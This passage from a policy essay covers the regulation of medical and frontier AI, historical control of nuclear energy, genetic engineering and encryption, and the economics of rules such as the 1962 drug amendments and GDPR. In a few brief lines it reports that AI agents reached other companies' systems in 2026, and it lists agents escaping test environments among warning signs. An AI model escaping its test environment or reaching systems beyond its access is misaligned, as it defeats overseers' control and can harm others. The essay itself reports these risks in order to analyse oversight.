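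Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterward. The plausible range for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The researchers suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the software to direct their attention.

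That is possible, but other things also changed. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, which was 74% more than in the first, and tired or hurried doctors may find fewer adenomas. Doctors working with AI in that period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the earlier rate without AI. Since such software usually helps doctors find more adenomas, this suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed, though a loss of skill could have offset part of the software's benefit.

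The Polish study had no similar centres without AI for comparison. A better study would introduce the software at randomly chosen centres first and test doctors at every centre without it. Until then, the Polish result is a good reason to measure doctors' unaided performance from time to time, but not to ban a tool that may be preventing cancers. In Kenya, there were signs that officers using AI Consult began to make fewer mistakes of their own, which suggests that the effect may depend on whether software explains its advice or only flags the problem.

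### Two state policies

American states license doctors, pharmacists and therapists, while the FDA regulates products. Software that does a doctor's job falls under both systems. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. States have taken different approaches.

Utah has an office that can relax state rules for a company testing an AI product under an agreed plan. In January 2026 the state began a pilot in which AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system worked more independently. Renewals are a relatively safe place to start because a doctor has already chosen the drug and the patient has already taken it.

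On 5 October, Utah went further and let AI from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes how supervision loosens in stages. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

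These stages will catch common mistakes but miss rare ones. If the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in 20, doctors would almost certainly see it among the first 100. If it made one with one patient in 1,000, there would be a 90% chance of no such mistake in the first 100 patients and a 61% chance of none in the first 500. That schedule seems acceptable for acne cream, where few mistakes do lasting damage, but it would be reckless for insulin.

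Neither pilot appears to have produced published data on patients' health. Doctronic's best-known figure comes from before the launch, when the company told officials that its AI had agreed with doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. That figure doesn't show whether patients benefited or how well the AI renews prescriptions, which is a different task from urgent care. A useful evaluation would compare the AI's patients with similar people who saw a doctor, counting side effects, missed diagnoses and how many people went without their medicine because they could not get an appointment.

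An Illinois law that took effect in August 2025 bans anyone from offering therapy through AI. It also bars licensed therapists from letting AI make treatment decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. Therapists can still use AI for notes and scheduling and, if the client consents, for some other support. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

Supporters of the ban have reason for caution. People who seek therapy may be suicidal, and no clinician is watching if a chatbot wrongly reassures them. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that the FDA had authorised no AI device for psychiatry or behavioural health by the end of 2025, so the state was not overriding a favourable federal review. But the law does not stop people from confiding in general chatbots that are not sold as therapists. It may drive out products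 designed for mental health, with crisis procedures and clinical advisers, and leave people with chatbots that have neither.

Illinois does not appear to have outcome data either. Researchers could compare suicide attempts and emergency visits there with those in neighbouring states before and after the ban, but only a large effect would stand out from everything else that affects them. Utah's policy at least makes a company generate records under supervision. A ban produces no such records, so it should set a date for legislators to review evidence from elsewhere and reconsider it.

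### Europe and Britain

In the European Union, a medical device above the lowest risk class needs a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that a national government has authorised to assess products. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs one. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI in such devices as high-risk and adds further duties. Makers will have to manage the quality of their training data, keep automatic logs and design the product so that a person can oversee it. Hospitals will have duties too, such as assigning competent people to that oversight.

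Makers were to meet these requirements from August 2027, but the EU has postponed the date to August 2028. Devices already on sale by then will have to comply only if their makers significantly change the design. In the meantime, the device rules still require clinical evaluation and monitoring after sale. Patients mainly lose the extra rules on data, logs and oversight, which would have helped investigators find out why a product had failed.

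Companies complain that the EU's AI Act and its medical device law overlap. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to exempt medical devices from the AI Act's direct requirements and add any necessary AI rules through device law instead. That would be simpler for manufacturers, but whether it would protect patients equally well would depend on rules that officials had not yet written.

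Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its device rules date from 2002 and let makers of the lowest-risk products, including a good deal of software, declare their own compliance. In September 2025 its regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, set up a national commission on AI in healthcare to advise it on a new framework. The members include clinicians, patient advocates and people from technology companies such as Google and Microsoft. The company representatives have useful knowledge, but their involvement creates a risk of regulatory capture.

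The British agency began by tightening monitoring. Since June 2025, device makers selling in Great Britain have had stricter duties to collect performance data and report serious incidents. The agency also runs AI Airlock, a scheme in which companies test products under supervision while officials learn which rules would work. Starting with monitoring makes sense for software that changes often, as long as officials have the staff to read what the companies send them.

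### Who should answer for errors

If an AI system contributes to an injury, the patient may be able to sue the clinician for negligence, the hospital for how it used the system, or the developer for a defective product. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers urged the FDA in October 2026 to place responsibility for these devices on developers. The groups were responding to the agency's August discussion paper, and argued that developers are best equipped to evaluate the tools.

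A developer can test its software on thousands of cases and correct a fault for every patient at once, while a doctor sees one answer at a time and cannot inspect the model. Making clinicians pay for the software's mistakes would not enable them to spot those mistakes, which the health workers in the Nigerian study mostly could not do.

Developers can reply that the clinician examines the patient, knows what the record leaves out and decides whether to follow the AI's advice. A doctor who bore no responsibility might stop checking that advice. The medical profession also claims the final say, so it can't easily disclaim all responsibility for the consequences. Healthcare Brew reports that guidance from the American Medical Association rejects AI that operates without a health professional's oversight.

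The exemption for decision-support software is based on the idea that a professional can review the basis of each recommendation and need not rely on it, which makes the professional the obvious person to blame. But the 2026 guidance lets developers disclose less about how their software works. A doctor may therefore be responsible for checking a product that the FDA has not reviewed and that she has limited means to check.

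In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that full FDA approval shields a device's maker from many injury claims under state law, but clearance through the 510(k) route generally does not. So the makers of the 21 listed AI devices with full approval have strong protection that the makers of most of the others lack.

It would be fairer to divide responsibility by who could have prevented the error. A clinician who gave an insulin app the wrong maximum dose should answer for it. The developer should answer if the app misheard "80" as "180", and the clinic should answer if it had ignored warnings about such mistakes. This requires logs of what the patient said, what the software extracted and what the clinician saw. Without them, each party can blame the others, and the patient has to work out who was at fault.

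When software acts without a clinician, the blame for its mistakes falls on the developer. Doctronic took out malpractice insurance for its AI before the Utah pilot began. The EU has also moved toward holding developers responsible. Its new product liability rules explicitly cover software and apply to products that go on sale from 9 December 2026. Under these rules, a court can order a company to disclose evidence, and it can presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. The developer must then show that its product was not at fault.

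## What happened when states controlled earlier technologies

Most laws on AI are too new to have much of a record, but governments have controlled other research for decades. The histories of nuclear energy, genetic engineering and encryption suggest what makes a technology easy or hard to control. Economists have also tried to measure the losses caused by particular rules, in studies of drugs, medical devices, phone apps and ChatGPT.

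### The nuclear monopoly

At the end of the Second World War, the US government owned every American plant that could make material for an atomic bomb. Congress kept this arrangement in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which provided for "Government control of the production, ownership, and use of fissionable material". Fissionable material is the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The President chose five commissioners to run a new Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the material, the plants that produced it and the reactors. Companies ran some of the plants, but only as contractors.

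The law also controlled ideas. Congress abolished patents on inventions that were useful only for producing fissionable material or building atomic weapons. Anyone who made a relevant discovery had to describe it to the commission, usually within 60 days. Information about weapons and nuclear power was secret by default, even if a private citizen had worked it out alone.

Secrecy did not stop the Soviet Union, the main rival of the United States, from testing a bomb in August 1949. It had help from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed on American designs before the law existed. The law also cut off Britain, a partner in the wartime project, but Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. Controlling nuclear material worked better. No private company or terrorist group has built a nuclear weapon, partly because enriching uranium or making plutonium takes large plants that are hard to hide.

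Under the monopoly, American companies could not own reactors. In June 1954 the Soviet Union connected a small reactor to its electricity grid, and two months later Congress let American companies build and own reactors under licence, a requirement that continues today. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* kept all the fuel in government ownership, though the commission could distribute it. Companies could not own fuel until 1964, after 18 years of state ownership. Under the 1964 law, which CustomsMobile reproduces in part, private ownership did not reduce the government's power to regulate the material.

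The private nuclear industry needed public insurance as well as legal permission. In 1957 private insurers would cover only $60 million of damage from a reactor accident, so Congress added $500 million of public cover and capped the industry's liability at the combined $560 million. One federal commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until the mid-1970s, when Congress split it up because the two jobs conflicted.

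Frontier AI also depends on a scarce input, the best chips, which only a few companies can make. But those chips are ordinary commercial goods with many harmless uses, and private companies already own most of them. In 1946 Congress only had to keep what the government had built, whereas a government that wanted a monopoly on AI would have to buy or seize an industry. Theft is also more dangerous with AI, because a thief who copies a model's weights needs only enough computers to run it, while a spy who stole a bomb design still needed a plant to make the plutonium.

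### The pause on genetic engineering

Control of recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, began with the scientists themselves. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment, and as far as anyone knows, researchers complied. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer.

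The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much American biology, turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary bench to a sealed laboratory with airlocks, and prohibited a few experiments. Some work also required weakened bacteria, such as a strain the microbiologist Roy Curtiss bred to need nutrients unavailable outside a laboratory.

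The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research bound only institutions that took NIH money, and the main penalty for breaking them was losing that money. Congress considered extending the rules to private companies in 1977 but passed no law. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further than the federal government and stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied them. From 1979 the NIH relaxed its guidelines as evidence accumulated that the risks were lower than first feared, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments.

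The rules did slow some researchers. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make bacteria produce human insulin had to fly to a military laboratory in England for the containment it needed, and the attempt failed. The company Genentech succeeded first that year, using genes that its partners had assembled chemically, which faced lighter restrictions than genes from human tissue. The FDA approved the resulting insulin in 1982. The delay to patients therefore seems to have been small, though nobody can know what other research the rules discouraged.

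No known epidemic or serious illness has come from these experiments. That could mean the precautions worked or the danger was small from the start. For most experiments the second explanation is more likely, because laboratories have since done vast numbers of them with light precautions and no known outbreak or serious illness has followed. In hindsight, then, the early rules were stricter than necessary, but they were reasonable given what was known at the time, and officials could loosen them without a new law.

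A government could not have controlled recombinant DNA by restricting access to a material, because the ingredients were cheap and bacteria copy themselves. Control was possible because a small community of researchers shared the worry and depended on one source of money. Frontier AI also has few leading developers, but investors and customers fund their work, so a government cannot simply attach conditions to research grants. The developers are also commercial rivals. Berg and his colleagues asked everyone to stop before anything had gone wrong, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training on their own models in 2026, acting separately and after their agents had reached other companies' systems.

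### Export controls on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the Cold War the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, and exporters needed a licence from the State Department. The government wanted its intelligence agencies to be able to read messages abroad, but it let Americans use whatever encryption they liked at home.

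By the early 1990s a US company could easily export encryption software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about a trillion keys. The browser maker Netscape therefore offered a 40-bit version abroad and a stronger 128-bit version to Americans. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message from the 40-bit version in eight days by trying keys on about 120 computers. Computers kept getting faster, so any fixed limit gave less protection each year.

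Phil Zimmermann, the programmer whom the government investigated, released a free, strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad despite the export rules. The rules did not cover printed books, so in 1997 supporters printed the program's source code, took the books to Europe and scanned them.

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein went to court to challenge the licence requirement for exporting encryption. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a district judge ruled for him on free speech grounds, and a three-judge appeals panel agreed in May 1999 by two votes to one. The appeals court then withdrew the panel's decision so that more of its judges could rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government let companies export most encryption products after a single technical review. A judge dismissed the rest of the lawsuit in 2003.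 Because the well-known 1999 appeals ruling was withdrawn, it is not a binding precedent and offers AI developers weaker protection than its fame suggests.

It is hard to say whether American export controls on encryption failed. They did not keep strong encryption from foreigners who sought it out, but they kept it out of many ordinary products for about a decade. The public does not know what American agencies learned as a result. The weaker export-grade encryption stayed in software after the policy ended, and in 2015 security researchers showed that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using it and then read the traffic.

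The US government tried export controls on AI models in 2026. The main weakness of such controls is that published model weights are as easy to copy as PGP. A developer that hasn't published its weights can still cut off a user. A frontier model also needs expensive hardware, whereas PGP ran on any home computer. But a ban could still do the same kind of harm as weak encryption. If the government withheld a model that finds software flaws, foreign hospitals would lose a tool for repairing their systems.

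### New drugs after 1962

Before 1962 an American drug company had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. In Senate hearings, critics complained that companies were charging high prices for minor variants of old drugs and making exaggerated claims about them. Then thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept it off the American market under the existing law, but the scandal helped build support for a stricter one. The 1962 amendments required proof that a drug was effective, removed a 180-day limit on the FDA's decisions and gave the agency power over clinical trials.

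*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) compared the number of new drugs after 1962 with an estimate of how many would have appeared without the law. Peltzman counted only chemicals that no company had sold before. He used figures for 1948 to 1962 to fit a formula that predicted each year's new drugs from the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The formula predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, but about 16 a year appeared, a gap of roughly 200 drugs over eight years.

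This method is weak because it counts the effects of everything else that changed after 1962 as effects of the law. Thalidomide itself might have made companies more cautious, and 15 yearly figures are not much to base a forecast on. Peltzman's comparison with Britain is a useful check, because thalidomide had hit Britain harder. In 1960–61 American companies introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as British ones, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. If the old ratio had held, America would have had a little over twice as many new drugs as it did. This suggests that the law had a large effect, though smaller than his formula implies. Peltzman thought the comparison understated the effect, because British companies also sold drugs in America and had to meet its rules.

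Losing 25 drugs a year is bad only if they would have been worth having. The FDA later applied the new standard to drugs it had approved only for safety between 1938 and 1962, in a review called Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI). According to agency figures in FDA Law Blog's *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*, officials reviewed about 3,400 products and by 1984 had found about 2,225 effective for at least one use, leaving about a third without such a finding. If the same share held for new chemicals, a perfect regulator would have stopped about 14 of the expected 41 each year. The law appears to have stopped 25, so it probably kept some effective drugs from patients as well as useless ones. The estimate is rough because many of the 3,400 products were not new chemicals.

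Peltzman tried to weigh both sides, using sales and expert ratings. He estimated that patients lost much more from missing effective drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones, a net cost equal to a tax of 5–10% on drug purchases. But he left drug safety to a separate study, so this figure excludes any deaths or injuries that the new trial rules prevented. To show that a rule was a mistake, a study needs to weigh the value of the lost products against the harm avoided.

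The burden of the new trials also depended on other laws. Hemphill and Sampat (2025), in *Patents, Innovation, and Competition in Pharmaceuticals*, explain that the trials used up part of a drug's patent term. A company that received a 17-year patent in 1970 and finished its trials in 1975 had only 12 years left to sell the drug without competition. Drug companies blamed this for the fall in new drugs. In 1984 Congress restored some of the lost patent time and made it easier for competitors to sell cheap copies afterwards, but kept the requirement to prove that drugs work.

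Regulators can also vary the speed of review. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that after a 2017 change lowered barriers to making generic drugs, more manufacturers entered and prices fell. It also finds very large net benefits from approving vaccines faster in 2020.

### Medical devices under lighter rules

A rule that changes for some products but not others allows a better comparison. The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes. Devices in the highest class generally need premarket approval, those in the middle class generally need 510(k) clearance, and makers of devices in the lowest class mostly need only to register. The agency has moved some types of device down a class, and *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compares how these types and similar ones that stayed in their class fared afterward.

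This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the unaffected group from the change in the affected one. If patents rose by ten a year for reclassified devices and by four for the others, the estimated effect is six patents a year. Rogers used three comparison groups: devices that had similar patenting or harm beforehand, devices for similar illnesses, and devices that the FDA moved to a lower class only later.

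| Outcome | From approval to clearance | From clearance to registration |
|---|---|---|
| Patents filed | At least 140% higher | 62% higher, but uncertain |
| New companies entering | 600% higher | 72% higher |
| Price of procedures using the devices | No clear change | 32% lower |
| Hospitalisations that makers and others reported | No consistent change, possibly a rise | 61–71% lower |

Some of these percentages start from a very low base. The 600% rise in new entry, for example, was from about one company a decade to seven for each type of device. The first column also covers only 12 types of device. Still, the results suggest that expensive review keeps companies out, especially small ones with little experience of the FDA. In a survey that Rogers cites, the average cost was $75 million for approval and $24 million for clearance.

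The fall in hospitalisations is surprising. Rogers's explanation is that companies could use compliance with the FDA's requirements as a defence in court, so they had more to lose from injuring patients once the requirements were removed. Two findings support this. Safety improved more at large companies, which cannot easily escape damages through bankruptcy, and it did not change after a 2015 deregulation of devices whose makers had no such defence. The first finding fits Shavell's point that liability works poorly on companies that cannot pay.

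Fiedler's *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”* questioned the safety results in an earlier version of the study. The FDA's injury database added reports from hospitals in 1991, distributors in 1993 and manufacturers in 1996, and many of the moves to the lowest class came in the same decade. A comparison group corrects for a change in reporting only if the change affects both groups equally. Rogers replies that the law strictly enforces the reporting of serious injuries, and that a reporting bias should also have appeared in 2015. These points partly answer the concern, but the safety finding remains less certain than the findings on patents and new companies.

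Fiedler also doubts that the results apply to other devices, because the FDA chose types it already considered relatively safe. Rogers accepts this limit and finds that moving a device type from approval to clearance tended to make harm more severe if the type had been on the market for less than about 30 years, and less severe if it was older. For moves from clearance to registration, the dividing line was about 63 years. No device built on a language model is close to either age. The study therefore supports easing the rules for well-understood devices, but it gives no reason to exempt software like the insulin app UpDoc from review now.

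### Apps after Europe's data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, restricts what companies can do with people's personal data. Fines can reach 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by almost half.

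Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, so Janßen and colleagues were more worried about apps that were never released. Nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, and the law appears to have deterred popular apps as well as hopeless ones. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Using a model of how people choose apps, Janßen and colleagues estimate that the law would eventually reduce the value that users get from apps by 32%.

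Their study mostly compares the periods before and after the law. They could not easily find an unaffected group, because the law applies to any company in the world that handles Europeans' data. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google was clearing old and low-quality apps out of its store at the same time. The store lost more than 116,000 apps on one day in March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect. The number of apps in Apple's store, which had always removed outdated ones, fell only slightly that year.

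This criticism seriously weakens the claim that the law removed a third of apps. It weakens the finding on new apps less, because their number also fell by about half in Apple's store, where Google's clear-out cannot explain the drop. A survey of 650 German developers also found that one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. But the number of new apps began to fall in 2017, before the law applied. Developers may have been preparing for the law, which the EU had passed in 2016, or the boom in apps may have been ending. The two years' notice gave companies time to adjust but made the law's effect harder to measure.

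Janßen and colleagues also found that apps asked for less sensitive data after the law, though this partly continued an earlier trend. They put no value on the extra privacy and left that judgement to policymakers. The 32% is therefore an estimate of the law's cost, and it cannot show whether the benefits justified it.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train it. The authority lifted the ban about four weeks later, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. The ban came suddenly and affected one country, which made it a useful natural experiment. Researchers used records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare Italian programmers with those in nearby countries.

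Within weeks of the ban, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) published the first result in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. They reported that Italians released about 50% fewer finished versions of software in the first two working days, before output recovered. A year later they replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which found no clear overall effect. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, then found a loss over four months of data on the same ban.

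| Study | Programmers | Countries compared with Italy | Period | Effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Over 8,000 | Austria, France | First two working days | About 50% fewer releases |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | First four working days | No clear change in total output |
| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | France, Portugal | Four weeks | 6.4% less output |

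The 50% figure concerns a rare event. On a typical day, about 2.4% of the programmers in that analysis released anything, and the ban cut this to about 1.2%. Their total activity did not clearly change. The later papers also disagree about beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced programmers did slightly more work without ChatGPT, and that project owners accepted more of their changes, perhaps because these programmers no longer spent time on its faulty code. Bonabi and colleagues found that access to ChatGPT raised beginners' output the most. They studied a longer period, which makes their result more convincing as an estimate of the effect of a month's ban, since a programming project rarely starts and finishes within four days.

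All three papers probably understate the effect of a complete ban, because searches for software that gets around blocks jumped in Italy and programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, another AI tool. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) adds that many of the programmers may never have used ChatGPT. The results are also out of date as a measure of AI's value, because programmers now rely on it far more than in 2023.

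Economists at WashU and the National University of Singapore looked at share prices instead. According to a summary by Mirova, an asset manager, shares in Italian companies whose work was more exposed to generative AI did about 8.7% worse than shares in similar European companies during the ban. One month's lost work is too little to explain that gap. If a company's shares are worth 15 years of profits, losing a month's profit should lower their price by about 0.6%. Investors may have feared a longer ban or more restrictions to come, or other news may have hurt the same companies.

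None of these studies measured privacy, which was the reason for the ban. To evaluate the ban fairly, researchers would need to know how many people's data the authority protected and whether OpenAI would have made the same changes without it. Kreitmeir and Raschky sensibly conclude that governments should consider the economic cost before banning a digital technology, but their evidence does not show that the cost of this ban exceeded its benefit.

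### Designing controls on AI

The three histories suggest that governments should place controls where something is scarce or few people hold it. For frontier AI, that means chips, large data centres and the handful of companies that train the models. Nobody can recall published weights, so rules about weights should focus on preventing theft and deciding what companies may publish.

Regulators also need a way to loosen or tighten controls without a new statute. The NIH could revise its guidelines as it learned more, but Congress had to pass laws in 1954 and 1964 to open nuclear power to companies. A law on AI could state the danger it is meant to prevent, let an agency update the technical limits, and require the agency to publish its reasons. Publishing the reasons matters because companies would press the agency to loosen the limits whether or not the evidence supported it.

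In medicine, Rogers's results support strict review for new types of device and lighter rules for familiar ones. For software, years on the market are probably a poor measure of familiarity, because a product can reach a million patients in months or change completely in an update. A better test would be how many patients have used that type of product under close monitoring, and whether its makers understand how it fails. A government that drops review should make sure that injured patients can still sue and that small companies carry enough insurance to pay them.

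Governments could make their rules much easier to evaluate. If they imposed a new duty on a random half of hospitals six months before the rest, researchers would have the comparison group that Janßen and colleagues lacked. Officials should also start counting injuries well before the rule begins and keep the method the same. Suppose a rule halves injuries from 1,000 to 500 a year, but better reporting raises the share that officials hear about from 10% to 40%. The official count would double from 100 to 200, making the rule appear harmful.

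These methods are of little use for the rarest and worst dangers. A rule that removed a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe could be extremely valuable, but even without it, there would be a 90% chance of no catastrophe in ten years. In that case, a study of the rule's first ten years would find its costs and no benefit. There are also too few frontier developers to divide into groups at random. Officials who control frontier models will have to rely on signs that appear sooner, such as how often agents escape their test environments, how quickly staff notice, and whether outside testers can steal a model's weights.

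## The first results of laws on frontier developers

Governments have begun to require developers to disclose some of these early signs. Laws on advanced AI models are in force in California, the European Union and China. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois enacted a similar one in 2026. The American laws mostly require developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, while the EU and China can also keep a model off the market.

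### What the laws require

California's law, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It is much milder than the vetoed bill it replaced, SB 1047. For example, it dropped a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes. It applies to any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

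These large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The framework must also cover the developers' use of their own unreleased models. According to the National Law Review, developers must review the framework every year and update it within 30 days of a material change. Every three months, they must send the state a summary of the risks from internal use.

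Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties, but they too must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They must not punish employees who report dangers. The California Legislature's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026) sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for large developers, including for failing to follow their own frameworks. Only the state's Attorney General can seek this penalty.

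New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill that would have barred the release of some dangerous models. The governor signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York still gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It also lets its financial regulator write further rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

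Illinois added a yearly audit of developers' safety practices by an independent third party (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to rules on selling shares, which make a company disclose its risks but don't let officials decide whether it is a good investment.

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Every provider must document its model, respect copyright and give information to companies that build products on it. Makers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Yicai, reports that the Commission's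 AI Office can now demand documents, examine a model, order changes and impose fines.

The duty to inform other companies could help the maker of an insulin app, who may know little about the language model inside it. The AI Office has opened a channel for such companies to complain about missing or inadequate documentation. None of the American state laws gives them a comparable right.

Since August 2023, China has required companies to assess the security of a generative AI service and file it with the internet regulator before offering it to the public, if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Officials call this filing, but it works much like licensing because a company cannot launch the service until they accept the filing. An accompanying standard has companies test their models with at least 2,000 questions and requires acceptable answers at least 90% of the time.

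The Chinese tests cover subjects such as subversion and discrimination. A 90% pass rate may be tolerable for offensive remarks but would be reckless for instructions on making a virus. The rule also exempts models that a company uses only internally. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) observes that the Chinese, European and American systems reflect different political and economic outlooks.

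| Law | Who has duties | Main duties | Penalties | Can the government block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Publish a framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | Similar, with incident reports in 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No |
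| Illinois, SB 315 | Closely follows California | Similar, plus yearly independent audits | Civil fines | No |
| EU, AI Act | All general-purpose models; more duties above 10²⁵ operations | Document the model; test and secure the most powerful ones | Up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, and it can recall a model |
| China, filing rule | Public services that could influence opinion | Assess security and file before launch | Suspension, and penalties under other laws | Yes, before launch |

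The European fines are far larger. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, a 3% fine is $600 million, while California's maximum for one violation is $1 million. A California penalty would hurt such a company mainly through bad publicity, although penalties for several violations could add up.

### Why the laws count calculations

Legislators want to identify dangerous models before anyone is hurt, and preferably before training ends. They cannot yet measure what an unfinished model will do, but its developer can estimate how much computation the training will take. For a standard language model, the developer multiplies the number of weights by the number of word fragments in the training data, then by six, because each weight takes part in about two operations when the model processes a fragment and about four more when the training algorithm calculates how to adjust the weight.

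Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text would take about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which exceeds the EU threshold but not the American one. Models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, so the amount of computation is a rough indicator of danger.

The threshold also spares small companies. Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Training with 10²⁶ operations would then take about 69 million chip-hours and cost $139 million, while 10²⁵ operations would cost about $14 million. A university laboratory is also unlikely to spend either amount on training a model.

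But the price of computation falls. If it halved every two years, the American threshold would cost about $35 million to reach after four years, and the law would start to cover developers far behind the leaders. Better methods cause the opposite problem, as DeepSeek and OpenAI's o1 showed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that thresholds can miss smaller, efficiently trained models with worrying abilities. Legislators acknowledge in *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future.

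The EU handles this problem better. A company can argue that its model is harmless despite exceeding 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can apply the stricter duties to a model below that number. In California, a state department can only recommend a new definition to the legislature.

The American revenue test leaves another gap. A start-up could raise $5 billion from investors and train a very powerful model before selling anything. SB 53 would still require it to report incidents, but not to publish a safety framework. A test based on spending, like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, would cover such a company.

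### Whether companies published

Many companies published safety frameworks before any law required it. Twelve did so after a 2024 summit in Seoul, where developers made voluntary safety commitments. SB 53 makes it harder for large developers to withdraw their frameworks. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also describes an emerging consensus on published frameworks.

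That agreement means less if the documents commit companies to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all twelve against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company finds, measures and reduces risks, and who inside the company makes and checks the decisions. The researchers scored each company on each criterion and recorded quotations and reasons for the score.

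Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score 54%, so companies could close much of the shortfall with methods already in use. The gap between the median and combined scores was largest in governance, where the median was 20% and the combined score would be 75%.

Most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed. None scored above 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. A usable limit might be a chance of less than 1 in 100,000 a year of an incident killing 50 people, but companies tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable". They also had few specific plans for a model that escaped their control, and mostly described research they hoped to do.

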